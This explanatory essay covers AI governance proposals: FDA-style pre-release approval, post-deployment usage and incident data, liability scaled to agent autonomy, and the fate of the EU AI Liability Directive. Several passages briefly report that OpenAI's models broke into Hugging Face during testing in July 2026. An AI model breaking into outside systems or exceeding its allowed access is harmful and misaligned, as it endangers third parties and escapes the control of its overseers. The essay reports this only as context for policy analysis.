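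Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, offered a counterargument in March 2025, when the institute responded to a draft of the code of practice. She compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses them. This is a good argument against leaving everything to the application stage, where thousands of companies might test for the same fault. However, engineers know what an engine has to do in any car. Predicting how a language model will behave in every product is much harder, and a model could pass its tests and still fail in a hospital.

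Carpenter and Ezell examine the analogy more closely. Stein and Dunlop cite a history of the FDA by Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm can continue. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator can refuse approval, and they try to keep its trust because they will need approval for their next product. That incentive could be strong for AI labs, which depend on frequent releases.

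But Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that make this possible for medicines and are weaker for AI. A drug regulator approves a specific molecule, while it is unclear whether an AI regulator should approve a base model, a modified version or a finished product. Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. They have good measures of liver damage, for example, and enough data to estimate how likely it is. With advanced AI, people may not know which harms to assign probabilities to. Risks can also spread from one AI system to another, and several companies may each control part of the process.

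Another condition is that the regulator can see when a company is developing or testing a product. A drug trial is hard to hide because it needs hospitals and patients. An AI company can test a model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such testing, and Stein and Dunlop's gate would have come too late to stop that. They borrowed too little from the FDA in this respect, because they proposed only that developers notify the regulator before a large training run, whereas the FDA has to approve a drug trial before the first volunteer takes part.

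Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval for AI. They think better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could solve some of these problems. This is close to Stein and Dunlop's plan to start with a light approval requirement and learn from it. The main difference is whether a regulator should have a veto while it is learning. An early veto would give companies a reason to share what they know, but the regulator would sometimes have to block or approve a model on poor evidence.

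### The US dispute in 2026

In 2026, the United States moved towards reviewing AI models before release, though without an agency like the FDA. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

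This is quite different from what Stein and Dunlop proposed. The FDA can veto a drug, but it agrees on a test protocol with the company in advance, so the company knows what it must prove. The US government showed that it could keep a model off the market, but it had not published comparable standards, so companies had a reason to please officials but no clear target for their safety work.

Opponents of an American approval system also have a constitutional objection. According to the essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, AI models produce information and so have some First Amendment protection. Requiring approval before release could therefore be an unconstitutional "prior restraint", in which the government blocks speech before anyone can hear it. The essay recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and a quick response to specific threats.

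The objection is more serious for a general chatbot than for software that controls a medical device, and its strength depends on whether courts treat the release of a model as speech or as the sale of a product. It also applies more to Stein and Dunlop's proposed approval gate, which would stop people from publishing a model, than to their proposal for incident reporting, which would not. The essay and their proposals overlap somewhat on limited release, since the essay accepts that cybersecurity defenders should get powerful new tools early, and Stein and Dunlop wanted small groups to use a model before the public did.

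## What did Dunlop propose for AI already in use?

Dunlop proposed that governments collect information on how people use AI and what harm it does. He also proposed that developers take on more of the legal liability for an AI agent as its users lose control over it. Both proposals come from papers he co-wrote, the first with Merlin Stein and the second with Lisa Soder, Julia Smakman and others.

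In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) asked what should happen after a model passes the kind of approval process they had proposed six months earlier. The article partly summarises Stein's doctoral work, so the framework is probably more Stein's than Dunlop's. In October 2024, Stein and colleagues turned the framework into a list of data that governments could request.

### Why tests before release are not enough

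Harm to society depends on how many people use a model, what they use it for and what they connect it to. A test before release can measure how well a model answers exam questions, but it can't show what happens when most recruiters in a country rely on it. Access to a web browser can also change a model's abilities, and two AI systems may interact in ways that nobody thought to test.

Stein and Dunlop note that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective steps follow. Collecting reports of AI incidents may therefore achieve little unless someone has the power and money to act on them.

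### Three kinds of information

Stein and Dunlop divide the information into three kinds. One of these, integration information, shows which companies build on a model, and in which sectors and places. Hosts, the companies that run models on their servers, hold most of it. A host can be the developer itself, as with OpenAI, or a cloud provider such as Microsoft, which hosts a model made by Mistral.

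Usage information, including activity logs, user feedback and reports of misuse, shows what people do with a particular product. The company that makes the application usually has it. The host also processes much of it, but its customers often expect their data to stay private.

Information on incidents and impacts covers harm, near misses and wider effects such as job losses. No company has all of it. People turned down for a job may not know that AI was involved, so governments would have to combine incident reports with surveys and economic statistics.

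Stein and colleagues argue that governments should link the three kinds of data. Suppose, for example, that applicants with certain names complain about several employers. Each complaint looks like a problem with one employer. But usage data might show that all of these employers screen CVs with AI, and integration data might show that their different products run on the same model. Together, the data would suggest a fault that the model's developer could fix once, and would identify other employers to warn. Someone would still have to test the model with identical CVs under different names to confirm the fault.

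The method works less well for open models. If companies and individuals run a model on their own hardware, there is no large host to ask for data.

### What governments should ask for

The October paper lists data points that governments could start with, along with the drawbacks of each.

| Data | What it could show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and volume of requests | Which applications most need research | The data is coarse, and a survey may be enough |
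| Use by sector | Whether a critical sector relies too much on AI or on a few suppliers | Competitors could learn where the gaps in the market are |
| Use by region | How AI affects local economies | Same as above |
| Time when a model is unavailable | The economic harm from failures | Competition already encourages hosts to avoid them |
| Purpose of requests, such as CV screening or therapy | Which uses regulators should look at first | Commercially sensitive |
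| Use of tools such as web browsers | How far AI could act by itself | May reveal proprietary information |
| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Over-reliance on AI and failures of safeguards | Privacy, and a biased sample |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers could learn from the data |
| Incident reports | Failures that others could avoid repeating | Cost, and the difficulty of defining an incident |

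Collecting such data has precedents in the UK, where the Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies and can compel businesses to answer surveys under a 2017 law. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop see a role for both voluntary and compulsory reporting. Voluntary reporting is more flexible, but the companies that choose to take part may not be typical. The three suggest that governments could begin cheaply by tracking public reports of harm, then consider an ombudsman for complaints and compulsory reporting of major incidents.

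### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots private things, so a government that could read their conversations would have a powerful means of surveillance. Stein and Dunlop themselves warn that government scanning of chats limits political freedom, and compare extreme forms of monitoring to the much-criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages.

They answer in the October paper that most of the data they want consists of totals that identify nobody. For chat logs, they recommend getting users' consent, anonymising the logs and giving access to as few employees as possible. They also mention that monitoring of use could be limited to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

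This is a good answer for figures on sectors and regions, but less convincing for chat logs. People who knowingly share their conversations may not be typical users, and removing names does not remove every identifying detail. Chat logs raise the greatest privacy concerns, but they would also be some of the best evidence of how a particular harm came about.

### Why it is hard to assign fault for an agent's actions

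Dunlop also worked on who should be liable when AI agents cause harm, in papers for workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. *Levels of Autonomy* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scale of autonomy to help courts allocate liability. *Position* (Pan, Swaroop and colleagues), a companion paper that Dunlop also co-wrote, examined who is best able to prevent harm and what precautions developers can reasonably take. Soder, Smakman, Dunlop and Oliver Sussman then expanded the scale into the policy brief that Interface published in April 2025.

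The brief is about tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation from someone they have no contract with. In a negligence case, they usually have to show that they suffered harm, that a particular person or company was responsible, and that reasonable care would have prevented the harm.

Agents make all three harder to show. The harm may be a lost job opportunity, which is difficult to value. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the software that connects it to outside tools, and the agent may have passed part of the task to another company's agent. The injured person may not know that an agent was involved.

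It may also be unclear what reasonable care would have required. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so its user and developer may not have foreseen what it did. If it misreads a vague instruction, a court would have to decide whether the user should have written a clearer one or the developer should have made the agent better at handling ambiguity.

### The five levels of autonomy

The scale runs from simple agents at level 1 to fully autonomous ones at level 5. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, whether the user or the agent decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use outside tools and websites.

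Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to get a flat's heating repaired. The electrician turns out to be unqualified and causes a fire that damages the flat next door. The electrician may be liable, but the neighbour might also want to claim against the landlord or the agent's developer. The table shows how responsibility for choosing the electrician could shift.

| Level | What the agent does | Who is mainly responsible |
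|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up electricians on one website when the landlord asks | Landlord |
| 2 | Fills in a booking form for the electrician the landlord has picked | Landlord |
| 3 | Compares electricians and recommends one, but needs approval to book | Landlord, though responsibility may start to shift |
| 4 | Chooses and books an electrician within a budget, using approved websites | Increasingly the developer |
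| 5 | Notices the fault, searches the whole web, then hires and pays someone without asking | Developer, though the landlord is still responsible for the decision to use such an agent |

Interface's brief is inconsistent about who is responsible at level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to move to developers at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text it stays largely with users up to level 3. This matters because many disputes could depend on whether a user who quickly clicked "approve" was still in control.

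Dunlop and his co-authors also use the scale to suggest when strict liability might be appropriate, which would mean the neighbour would not have to prove that anyone was careless. They think level 5 agents may be risky enough to justify this, and that level 4 agents may be too if their built-in checks are weak. They hope developers would then add approval steps and other controls to reduce their liability.

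In the brief, "developer" covers everyone who builds the model or the software around it. The brief proposes making these companies jointly responsible, so that the neighbour does not have to work out which of them made the mistake. The companies would still have to divide the cost among themselves. The brief notes that stronger companies often use contracts to push legal burdens onto weaker ones, and joint liability alone would not prevent that.

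### The comparison with self-driving cars

The scale is based on UK law for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for the way a car drives itself. The company behind the system, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible instead. The person keeps other duties, such as making sure passengers wear seatbelts. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates the injured person promptly, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

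Dunlop and the other authors borrow the link between liability and control, along with several practical arrangements. A car can hand control back to its driver after enough warning, and an agent could ask its user to take over a decision. Car manufacturers must share data that helps establish fault, and agents could keep logs and carry identifiers for the same purpose. With compulsory insurance, the neighbour in the example could get the flat repaired while the insurer used the agent's logs to decide whom to pursue.

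The comparison between agents and self-driving cars is weakest on safety standards. The UK has to authorise a self-driving car before anyone can use it on the road, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) explains that the required safety level is at least that of "careful and competent human drivers". Agents need no such authorisation, and there is no single human standard for a system that might both book electricians and write software. The authors accept that users therefore have a greater duty to choose their agents carefully.

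The paper also acknowledges that there was little evidence that the UK's liability rules worked, because self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads. The 2024 Act is a good example of how to prepare for a new technology, but it cannot show that the same approach would compensate people quickly or make developers more careful.

An agent's level of autonomy may also be less stable than a car's. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, and defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. The landlord might turn off approval for small repairs and so move the same agent up a level in seconds, so a court would need to know the settings at the time.

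*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes classifying the interaction instead, by whether a person uses an agent purely as a tool, plans with it, or finds that it has drifted away on its own. This would suit a landlord who had worked out the repair with the agent over a long conversation, but a court would have to reconstruct what the two had planned.

Linking liability to control also creates a bad incentive. An operator could avoid liability by failing to control its agent, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out. The Interface brief anticipates this problem and keeps users partly responsible for deciding to use a very autonomous agent. Noam Kolt, one of Dunlop's co-authors on *Levels of Autonomy*, has suggested dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. That seems a better test for a landlord who could easily have required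 approval but chose not to. But it might also make large companies pay for other people's mistakes just because they can afford to.

### The AI Liability Directive

In early 2024, Dunlop told the European AI Fund that liability should be near the top of the year's agenda. He wanted the law to place responsibility on whoever had control over AI's effects. He called the Product Liability Directive and the original proposal for an AI Liability Directive a good start, but saw significant gaps in how they dealt with immaterial damage and the burden of proof. He wanted the EU to resume work on the AI Liability Directive and clarify its scope.

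The proposed directive would have made it easier for people to prove their case. According to the European Commission, a company's failure to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would have been an important reason to ease the burden of proof. The Mozilla Foundation explains that the proposal also covered immaterial harm, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy, which product liability law leaves out. It did not cover harm to groups or to society, so it would still have missed some of the harm that Dunlop and Stein wanted governments to monitor.

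The proposal had opponents in the Parliament as well as among governments. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary and wanted the Parliament to reject it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The US vice president, JD Vance, had just criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris, but the article notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission officially withdrew it in October 2025.

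The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault, including for defects that arise as an AI system learns after release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that a court can presume a defect if the company withholds technical evidence the court has ordered it to produce. This partly addresses Dunlop's concern about the burden of proof.

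It does much less about immaterial damage. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The landlord's neighbour might have a claim for damaged property, but would still need to show that the agent was defective. A job applicant who suffered discrimination would have to rely on other laws.

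The security incidents of summer 2026 revived the debate. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development as well as products on sale. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. However, fines under the Act do not compensate people who are harmed.

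### How much monitoring happens now

The EU has adopted part of what Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop proposed on incidents. The AI Act requires incident reporting for models that pose systemic risk. Articles 72 and 73 also require monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems, but they will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply in December 2027. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but may not cover future incidents.

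The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered "monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The AI Office sent the requests after deciding the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. This supports the case for compulsory reporting, though requests to a few developers after an incident are quite different from the regular reporting of data that the October paper proposed.

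Some developers publish usage data voluntarily. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, uses anonymised conversations to show what kinds of work people do with its Claude models. Such data helps answer the paper's questions about what requests are for, and it shows that a company can publish useful figures without releasing the conversations. But each company chooses what to publish and covers only its own products, and the figures are not linked to reports of harm. A regulator trying to trace the fault in the CV-screening example would still have to ask the employers, the application makers and the model's host separately.
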